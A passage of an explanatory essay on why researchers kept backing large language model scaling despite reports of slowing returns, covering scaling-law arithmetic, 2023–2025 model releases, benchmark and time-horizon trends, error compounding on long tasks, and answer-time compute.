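# Why many AI researchers back large language models despite signs of slowing returns

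## What is being scaled, and what counts as a slowing return?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text and is then trained further for uses such as chatbots and programming assistants. From about 2020, the companies that build LLMs improved them largely by scaling, which means using bigger networks, more text and more computing. Between 2023 and 2025, many observers saw signs that scaling was producing smaller improvements than before. Most of the leading laboratories, and many researchers outside them, still treated LLMs as the main route to more capable AI, while critics took the same signs as evidence that the field had chosen the wrong method. The slowdown did not last. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen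 about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

People who argued about the slowdown often meant different things by it, and the differences are hard to see without some of the mechanics.

### From raw text to a working model

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the first stage of training, called pretraining. The parameters start at random values. The model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts all the parameters to make the actual text more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model.

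The score that guides this process is the loss, the model's average surprise at the text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model, having seen "I", gives "really" a probability of 0.05. It then gives "like" 0.20 and "chocolate" 0.02. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05 - \ln 0.20 - \ln 0.02}{3} = \frac{3.00 + 1.61 + 3.91}{3} \approx 2.84$$

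A model that gave "chocolate" 0.04 instead would score 2.61. Lower is better, and researchers measure the loss on text that they kept out of training, so that a model gains nothing by memorising. (The same quantity also goes by the names cross-entropy and log-perplexity.)

Larger models predict text better. Any predictor can be used to compress files, because a well-predicted token takes few bits to store. Greene used this to compare three sizes of the Qwen3 model on news articles published a year after the models. Not counting the space the model itself takes up, the version with 0.6 billion parameters compressed the articles to 0.80 bits per byte of text, the 4-billion version to 0.66 and the 14-billion version to 0.60, compared with 3.03 for the ordinary compression program gzip. The second increase in model size improved compression less than the first.

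A base model only continues text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, partly by having it imitate good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and rewards for success change its parameters. In Raschka's summary, pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Inference is the everyday use of the finished model, which produces one token, adds it to the text, and predicts the next. The parameters no longer change, but every token takes computing power, and a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, uses a lot of it.

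A laboratory can use extra computing power at any of these stages, but the classic scaling laws and most of the talk about a "wall" are only about pretraining.

### The law and its arithmetic

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as the network, the data or the computing grew, and that the network's shape (its depth or width) hardly mattered. When computing was used most efficiently, loss was proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05.

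That exponent is so small that ten times the computing cuts the loss by only 11%, multiplying it by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the computing, or about a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues already wrote in 2020 that power laws bring diminishing returns, and that the trend must eventually level off because language is never fully predictable.

Their formula had no term for that unpredictable remainder. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted

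$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the lowest possible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because a writer could always have chosen another word. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by the network's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by limited training data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these terms are, while the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Together the two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that scaling can reduce. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a bigger network must be trained on less text.

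The two teams disagreed on how to divide extra computing between a larger network and more text. Given ten times the computing, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the network 5.5 times larger and the text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the difference to the schedule that sets the size of each parameter adjustment during training. The earlier team had used the same schedule for all runs, which made short training look worse than it was. To test their finding, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test.

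The published constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding added to the error. Their corrected constants are $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

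With the corrected formula it is easy to work out what more computing should buy, starting from Chinchilla and letting network and text grow equally:

| Computing (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
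| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, the next by 0.035 and the one after that by 0.023, and each costs ten times as much as the last. (The lower rows lie far outside the range of the fitted data, so they are illustrations more than forecasts.)

The table also shows that the apparent return on scaling depends heavily on whether we measure the reducible loss or the total. Ten times the computing removes 34% of the reducible loss but under 3% of the total. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) puts the exponent for the reducible loss at about 0.178, which means that halving it takes about 50 times the computing. The well-known factor of a million comes from applying Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 to the total loss, and it would hold for the reducible loss only if that had the same exponent. Both calculations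 are correct, so people can make scaling look hopeless by quoting the million or healthy by quoting the 50.

Neither formula is a law of nature. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory to explain theirs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls such laws local empirical models, whose slopes can differ from one setting to another. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that more flexible statistical methods fit even Hoffmann and colleagues' own data better than their formula does.

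### Three things that people call slowing

Sometimes "slowing" only means that loss is following the scaling law, under which each tenfold increase reduces loss by less than the one before, as the table shows. This would not have surprised anyone in 2024 who had understood the 2020 paper, and a laboratory that saw it would have learned nothing new about its method.

A second kind of slowing, in which a model has a higher loss than the law predicts for its size and data, would be real news. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, raised this possibility in late 2024 when he said that scaling laws are "not physical laws" and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips had. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes the remark as a sign of changing opinion. But such a shortfall is difficult for outsiders to establish, because they need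 the loss, the parameter count and the number of tokens, and laboratories seldom publish any of them. A chart of loss against calendar date is not enough, because a flat stretch may only mean that nobody trained a much larger model in those years. A LessWrong user makes this point about OpenAI in *gw's Shortform* (2026), and Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis.

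Deliberate choices can also look like a shortfall. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They accept a higher loss than they could have reached with the same training budget because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users.

The remaining sense of slowing is financial. The law may hold perfectly while the next step costs more than anyone will pay. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), GPT-3 took about 70 times the computing of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. At the 0.178 exponent, such a step cuts the reducible loss by a little more than half. Whether that is worth the price depends on what people can do with the better model, which the formula doesn't measure. Forethought calls the scaling "poor but predictable". It argues that early champions knew the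 returns per dollar were bad from the start, but were impressed because there was so much room left to raise spending and because the possible rewards, up to replacing more than half of human labour, were so large.

### Why loss and ability can move apart

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens matter little. If a model starts getting the one decisive line of a proof right, its average loss may hardly change. A model could also lower its loss by getting better at predicting the boilerplate in web pages.

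Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in usefulness. The corrected formula gives losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap of little more than 1%. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7% better than Gopher. Kaplan and colleagues approached this by imagining a random string added to every text. The loss would rise by a constant that no model could remove, and percentage improvements would look smaller even though the models were as good as before. They suggested that what matters is the distance to the lowest achievable loss, and that even a small step towards it could markedly change what a model can do.

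Post-training weakens the link between loss and capability even more, because pretraining loss describes only the base model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress in measured ability accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The one measure that showed no such acceleration was a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

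The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its old trend but two broad indexes of capability did not. Researchers at METR, the evaluation group for which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham wrote their analysis, have suggested that models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens. The Swedish news site Techkoll summarises this hypothesis in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

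Senior researchers in the industry disagree about how far to trust loss as a measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a lot of data, so researchers should track progress on prediction. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. That omission matters a great deal for 2023 to 2025, so a flat loss curve from those years is evidence about pretraining but only weak evidence about the products people were using.

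### Where the confidence came from

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay reviewing seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but those programs were overtaken by others that had less built-in knowledge and used far more computing for search or learning. The lesson was bitter because it made so much clever work seem irrelevant. Sutton's argument favours any general method that keeps improving as computing gets cheaper. It does not single out models that imitate human text, though many people in the field later read it as a justification for building them.

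At the time, the idea that scale alone could produce the range of human intellectual skills was unfashionable, and according to Forethought, most researchers were looking for better network designs. GPT-3 changed many minds in 2020. It was built much like GPT-2 but was far larger, with 175 billion parameters, and it wrote noticeably better text. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. The drop in prediction error had come with improvements that anyone could see.

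*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer's strongest argument is that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing. The Skeptic replies that nobody wants next-token prediction for its own sake, that models already beat people at it, and that many benchmark questions reward memory. The Believer answers that accurate prediction requires understanding, at least in the limit, because a model must grasp the psychology of the characters in a new short story to continue it well. The GPT-4 forecast is weaker evidence for this than the Believer supposes, because it shows that a performance curve can be extended but not what the curve measures.

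### Three claims that need separate evidence

Supporters of LLMs hold different views. The weakest position worth arguing about is the continuation claim, that LLMs will keep improving substantially with known methods. Raschka holds this position, arguing that pretraining had become boring rather than exhausted and that some gains still come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much computer code to include in the training text.

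The sufficiency claim, that scaling LLMs is enough to reach human-level AI, is much stronger. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, came close to it in May 2022 when he wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", which Marcus quotes and rejects. But de Freitas also listed efficiency and safety among the things left to work on, and few people defend the claim without qualification. Patel gave a 70% chance to a weaker version, that scaling together with better algorithms and hardware will bring human-level AI by 2040.

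The priority claim is that LLMs are now the best use of most of the people and money in AI research. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, also opposes this claim. He argues that investors and governments should keep funding AI but place long-term bets on different ideas, with scaling as perhaps one part of the solution.

Problems with scaling affect these claims differently. If models began to perform worse than the scaling law predicts, the continuation claim would be in doubt unless post-training or inference made up the difference. If the law held but the next step cost too much, LLMs might still be sufficient in principle but a poor way to spend the next hundred billion dollars. A laboratory can also act on the priority claim while doubting sufficiency, because it expects today's models to earn back their costs or to help its researchers find whatever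 comes after them.

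## Did progress slow between 2023 and 2025?

Between 2023 and 2025, larger base models disappointed the companies that built them, but the best models on sale improved faster than before on most broad tests. Much of the disagreement about whether progress slowed came from people who looked at only one of these facts.

### The reports of November 2024

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and for the next year and a half no laboratory released anything that felt like a comparable jump. Three press reports then offered an explanation within five days of each other. The first was The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (2024), about an OpenAI model called Orion. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* (2024) quotes the report at length. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than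 the last flagship model. Employees who tried it found it better, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it might not beat earlier models at coding.

Two days later, Ilya Sutskever made the complaint on the record. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, had been an early champion of scaling, and had recently left to start a rival company. As Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported for Reuters, Sutskever believed that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. (Sutskever's new company was working on an alternative, so this was not a neutral opinion.)

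Bloomberg then reported similar problems at two more laboratories in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (2024), which NDTV republished. A new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted. Orion had done poorly on coding questions it hadn't been trained on, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it with.

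Apart from Sutskever's remark, all of this came from anonymous insiders, and the models were judged against what people had hoped for. None of the reports gave a loss or a model size, so we can't tell from them whether the models did worse than the scaling law predicts, or matched its prediction but seemed poor value for money.

### The big models of 2025

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it the company's largest model and compared it with GPT-4o, the standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.5 scored 71%, GPT-4o 54% and o3-mini 80%. Their scores on a 2024 mathematics competition were 37%, 9% and 87% respectively, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, 38%, 31% and 61%. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for 57% to 63%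 of queries, depending on the type. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on AI systems, lists GPT-4.5's price as 15 times GPT-4o's for input text and 10 times for output text.

GPT-4.5 cost customers far more than the standard model and was somewhat better, but it did much worse at mathematics and coding than a small, cheap model. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (2025), tried to check whether it had also fallen short of the scaling trend. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because the releases were so close together, differences between the models should mostly reflect computing power rather than better methods. tmychow fitted a curve relating these models' benchmark scores to the computing power used, then extended it to GPT-4.5, which had used about ten times the pretraining compute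 of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 fell on the curve or slightly above it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also said in The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* (2025) that the model matched projections from earlier models.

The check is rough, since the compute figure is an outside estimate and post-training had improved a lot since Llama 3. But it is better evidence than people's disappointment with GPT-4.5, which looked poor mainly because so many better-trained models had appeared since GPT-4.

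Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes scores that make this easier to see. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. (Published scores for the same model can differ by a point or two between versions of the index.)

| Model | Released | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
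| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 118–131 |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 142.3 | 140–144 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 131–139 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 132.7 | 123–135 |
| o3 (reasoning) | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144–149 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |

In the table, GPT-4.5 scores 11 points above GPT-4, a larger gap than the 7 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The older scores are very uncertain, and some of the 11 points must come from two years of better methods. Still, GPT-4.5 appears to have improved on GPT-4. However, it scored five points lower than o1, which came out two months earlier.

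Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, was a clearer failure. Its Maverick version scored below a DeepSeek model that had come out two weeks earlier and was also free to download. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), a much bigger version, Behemoth, used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 without clearly beating the best competing models. Llama 4 shows that a company can use a lot of compute and gain little from it, but it is weak evidence about LLMs in general, because other companies got better results that spring with less.

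OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, promising "a significant leap in intelligence" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Wildeford, in *GPT-5* (2025), found that people with a good record of judging models were lukewarm about it. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no improvement for mathematical work, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson found the model poor at predicting elections.

GPT-5's name raised expectations that the model was not built to meet. Each earlier whole number in the GPT series had meant roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model gave better returns, and it was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. GPT-5 therefore does not show what a hundredfold increase would do.

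*Notes and updates on GPT-5* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that progress had not stalled, but it concedes too much in accepting that GPT-5 was no big step up from GPT-4. GPT-5 scores 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index, more than three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The step that felt small was from o3, which was less than four months old and scored only three points lower than GPT-5.

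The last piece of evidence for a slowdown is a sentence from November 2025 that critics often repeat in shortened form. In *TPUv7*, an article about Google's AI chips for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not managed a full-scale pretraining run that led to a "broadly deployed" new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The words "broadly deployed" matter because OpenAI did complete GPT-4.5, sold it as a preview and soon withdrew it. In the same passage, they praise Google for managing such a run with Gemini 3, so their claim was about trouble at OpenAI, not the whole field. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's losses fell much more slowly through 2025 than they have since, which is consistent with that claim.

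Part of the reason for the slowdown is that hardly anyone was scaling up training compute. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that Epoch's Josh You estimated a hundredfold increase would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and called that "pretty irresponsible". Only a few models of the period, such as GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4, used enough compute to test whether much larger training runs still brought worthwhile gains, and Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

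### What rose faster

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on a measure from METR.

METR's measure needs some explanation. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks that take from seconds to many hours, and then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

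$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which equals one half at zero. A model therefore succeeds half the time on tasks for which $t = h$, and $h$ is its time horizon. The horizon measures how much human work a task represents, not how long the model runs. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

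METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks instead of 170, estimated that models' time horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, o3 two hours, GPT-5 three and a half hours, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, over five hours.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Changing the set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes the shape of the trend. The original straight-line fit explained 98% of the variation, which METR took as strong evidence of exponential growth, but a good fit to past data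 can't rule out a later change in the trend.

The trend had not slowed by early 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours. By then, however, the test was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. The trend up to 2025 doesn't depend on any of these details, because GPT-5's horizon was about sixty times GPT-4's and no revision has come close to removing a gap of that size.

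Epoch AI studied the question again, more carefully, in April 2026. It used four measures: its own index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined score from several mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight types of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity. It fitted them to early data only, checked how well they predicted later results (mainly those from the next six months), then added one more data point and repeated the process. Epoch was therefore comparing the curves on their forecasts rather than on how closely they matched past data, which is the usual test.

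A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, fit best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so the study doesn't establish exactly how fast progress became. A single straight line fit best on WeirdML, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks in the trend.

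The best-fitting pair of lines also explains how both camps could be looking at real data. Someone who followed only the ordinary models, which the November 2024 reports mostly covered, would have seen no acceleration.

### Can the rising scores be trusted?

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Laboratories had made these subjects a priority, and automatic checking makes them ideal for reinforcement learning. Progress in legal argument or editing might have been much slower, and these charts would not show it. METR has found a related problem within software. It notes on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that performance drops substantially when graders assess the whole piece of work instead of only checking whether it passes automatic tests.

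A harsher objection is that the scores are partly fake. Benchmark questions and answers get posted online and end up in training data, so a model can recall an answer without being able to work it out. Researchers call this contamination. In a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5 that Lockwood transcribed, OpenAI staff said that tests designed for people become "somewhat degenerate" for a model that may have been trained on the whole internet. They preferred to measure loss on the company's private code, which they knew was nowhere online.

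However, leaked answers don't explain the pattern of 2024 and 2025 very well. A bigger model remembers more. In OpenAI's launch figures, for example, GPT-4.5 got 62.5% on SimpleQA, a quiz about obscure facts, while o3-mini got only 15%. If the competition mathematics scores came from remembered solutions, GPT-4.5 should have done better there too, but it scored 50 points lower than o3-mini.

The suspicion that laboratories trained models on problems *resembling* the tests is harder to dismiss. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code partly does this, and Orion's trouble with unfamiliar coding questions suggests that the benefit of such practice can be narrow. Progress on WeirdML neither sped up nor slowed down, which also fits, since laboratories had not been training for its unusual conditions. So the acceleration was probably real but uneven, and strongest where laboratories had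 aimed for it.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

A model can seem to stand still on short questions while the length of the tasks it can finish grows quickly. Suppose that a task consists of $n$ steps, that the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and that a single mistake ruins everything. The chance of finishing is $p^n$. Setting this to one half gives the length that the model completes half the time:

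$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and any one of them fails the task, a model with 90% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy the length is 69 steps, at 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a benchmark of single steps, where it adds less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length.

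*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks make progress look slower than it is. It suggests that if the value of an AI worker depends on how long a job it can finish, continued spending may be worthwhile even when accuracy per step has nearly stopped rising.

The formula is right, but it isn't enough to make the case for scaling. Suppose, as a crude approximation, that the rate of step errors falls in proportion to the reducible loss. Using ten times as much computing removes about 34% of that loss, so models can complete tasks only one and a half times as long. On METR's tasks, the length increased sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which would require roughly ten billion times as much computing under this assumption. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so nearly all of the improvement must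 have come from something other than the size of the training run.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how models perform over many steps, using a task designed so that neither knowledge nor planning could be the problem. They gave each model a small dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any working, accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

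Larger models lasted for many more steps than small ones, although the small ones could do a single step almost perfectly. The benefit of size didn't appear to shrink over the range tested, but the team tested at most four sizes per family, too few to propose a scaling law.

### Do errors really compound?

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a pessimistic conclusion from the same formula in 2023. He argued that a model which produces one token at a time has some chance of going wrong at each token, so the chance of an entirely correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. With an error rate of 1% per token, a thousand-token answer would be entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts. On this view, long answers are bound to fail, and no realistic amount of scaling can fix that.

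LeCun and Sinha's team both use $p^n$, the chance of completing $n$ steps without a mistake if each step has probability $p$ of being correct. LeCun looks at what happens as $n$ grows, while Sinha's team looks at what happens as $p$ gets close to 1. The dispute is over whether the error rate stays constant from step to step and whether a model can recover from a mistake.

Neither holds up very well when tested. To test the first, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the record had no errors, because the record was long, and it fell further the more errors they inserted. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way had apparently learned that a record full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them. Making the model bigger did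 not fix this. Ordinary LLMs therefore did worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because mistakes led to more mistakes.

Reasoning models, by contrast, did not perform worse when errors were planted in the record, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without written working could not complete even four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models write many more tokens before answering, which should have made them worse if every token carried a fixed risk of unrecoverable failure. But a wrong token causes failure only if nothing written afterwards can correct it, and a model that checks its work can often do so. Kwa and colleagues likewise list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of longer time horizons.

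Some evidence supports LeCun. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reports that METR's early results fit a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work in a task, much like radioactive decay. This pattern would appear if tasks were chains of steps and models seldom recovered from a bad one. It implies that a model's horizon at 80% success should be about a third of its horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, or about a quarter. With a constant risk of failure, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under a minute.

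People did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would have put their success rate below 1% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than AI models at fixing their earlier errors. The gap could also be a statistical effect of pooling people of different skill, because the strongest keep succeeding on tasks that are too long for the others.

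The half-life rule fits later models less well. Todd estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 14 hours, but reaches 80% only on tasks that take one hour. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% figure would be four and a half hours. The model fails at a fair number of fairly short tasks but completes many that would take a person more than a day, so length alone is a poor predictor of failure. Ord anticipated that this could happen if some tasks carry much more risk per minute than others. In that case, the remaining errors come more from particular kinds of work the model is bad at than from mistakes building up over long tasks.

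## What does more computing at answer time buy?

The small reasoning model o3-mini beat the far larger GPT-4.5 at mathematics, partly because it does much more work on each question. A laboratory pays for training once but pays for inference compute, the computing used to produce answers, every time somebody asks a question, so progress from this source could also run into limits.

### Four ways to spend it

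The most direct way to use more computing at answer time is to let the model write more before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can handle a problem that needs more arithmetic only by spreading the work over many tokens. It can also use the text to store intermediate results and correct earlier mistakes. Models have to be trained to use the extra tokens well, mostly through reinforcement learning. But each token depends on the ones before it, so twice as much working takes at least twice as long.

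Independent attempts avoid the wait because they can run in parallel. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce a different attempt each time. A program can then pick the most common final answer or pass every attempt to a checker, which may be a set of software tests, a program that verifies formal proofs, or a second model trained to score answers.

Teams of agents combine all of these methods. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running code, reads the result and decides what to do next. In a team, one copy of the model divides up a project, other copies work on the pieces, and others review the results. A team can take on work far too long for a single chain of reasoning, but it still needs a way to tell good pieces from bad ones.

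### A hundred tries at one problem

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A model that is right 1% of the time has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 tries.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
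|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

With $n$ attempts, a model can solve roughly the problems it has at least a $1/n$ chance of solving on each attempt. If its chances on a benchmark's problems are spread evenly over the powers of ten, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems. The gains continue for a long time, but each one takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. More attempts don't help with problems the model has no chance of solving, for example when a fixed misconception makes it repeat the same mistake.

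The 63% is the chance that at least one attempt is right. Voting won't pick out that answer, because on average one attempt in a hundred is right, and any wrong answer that turns up three or four times will usually win. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is right 75% of the time and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 25% and 2% of the time.

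Even a fairly good checker can be too weak. Take the model that is right 1% of the time, and a checker that accepts every right answer but also lets through 5% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are actually right is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%$$

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so a thousand more tries produce more accepted answers, but about five in six of them are still wrong. Repeated attempts therefore work very well in programming and formal mathematics, where checks are strict and easy to run, and much less well for a business plan.

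### The experiments of 2024

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 with a chart of its accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose steadily as the model used more computing at answer time, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the amount of computing. The axis had no numbers, so outsiders could not work out how much computing a given gain required.

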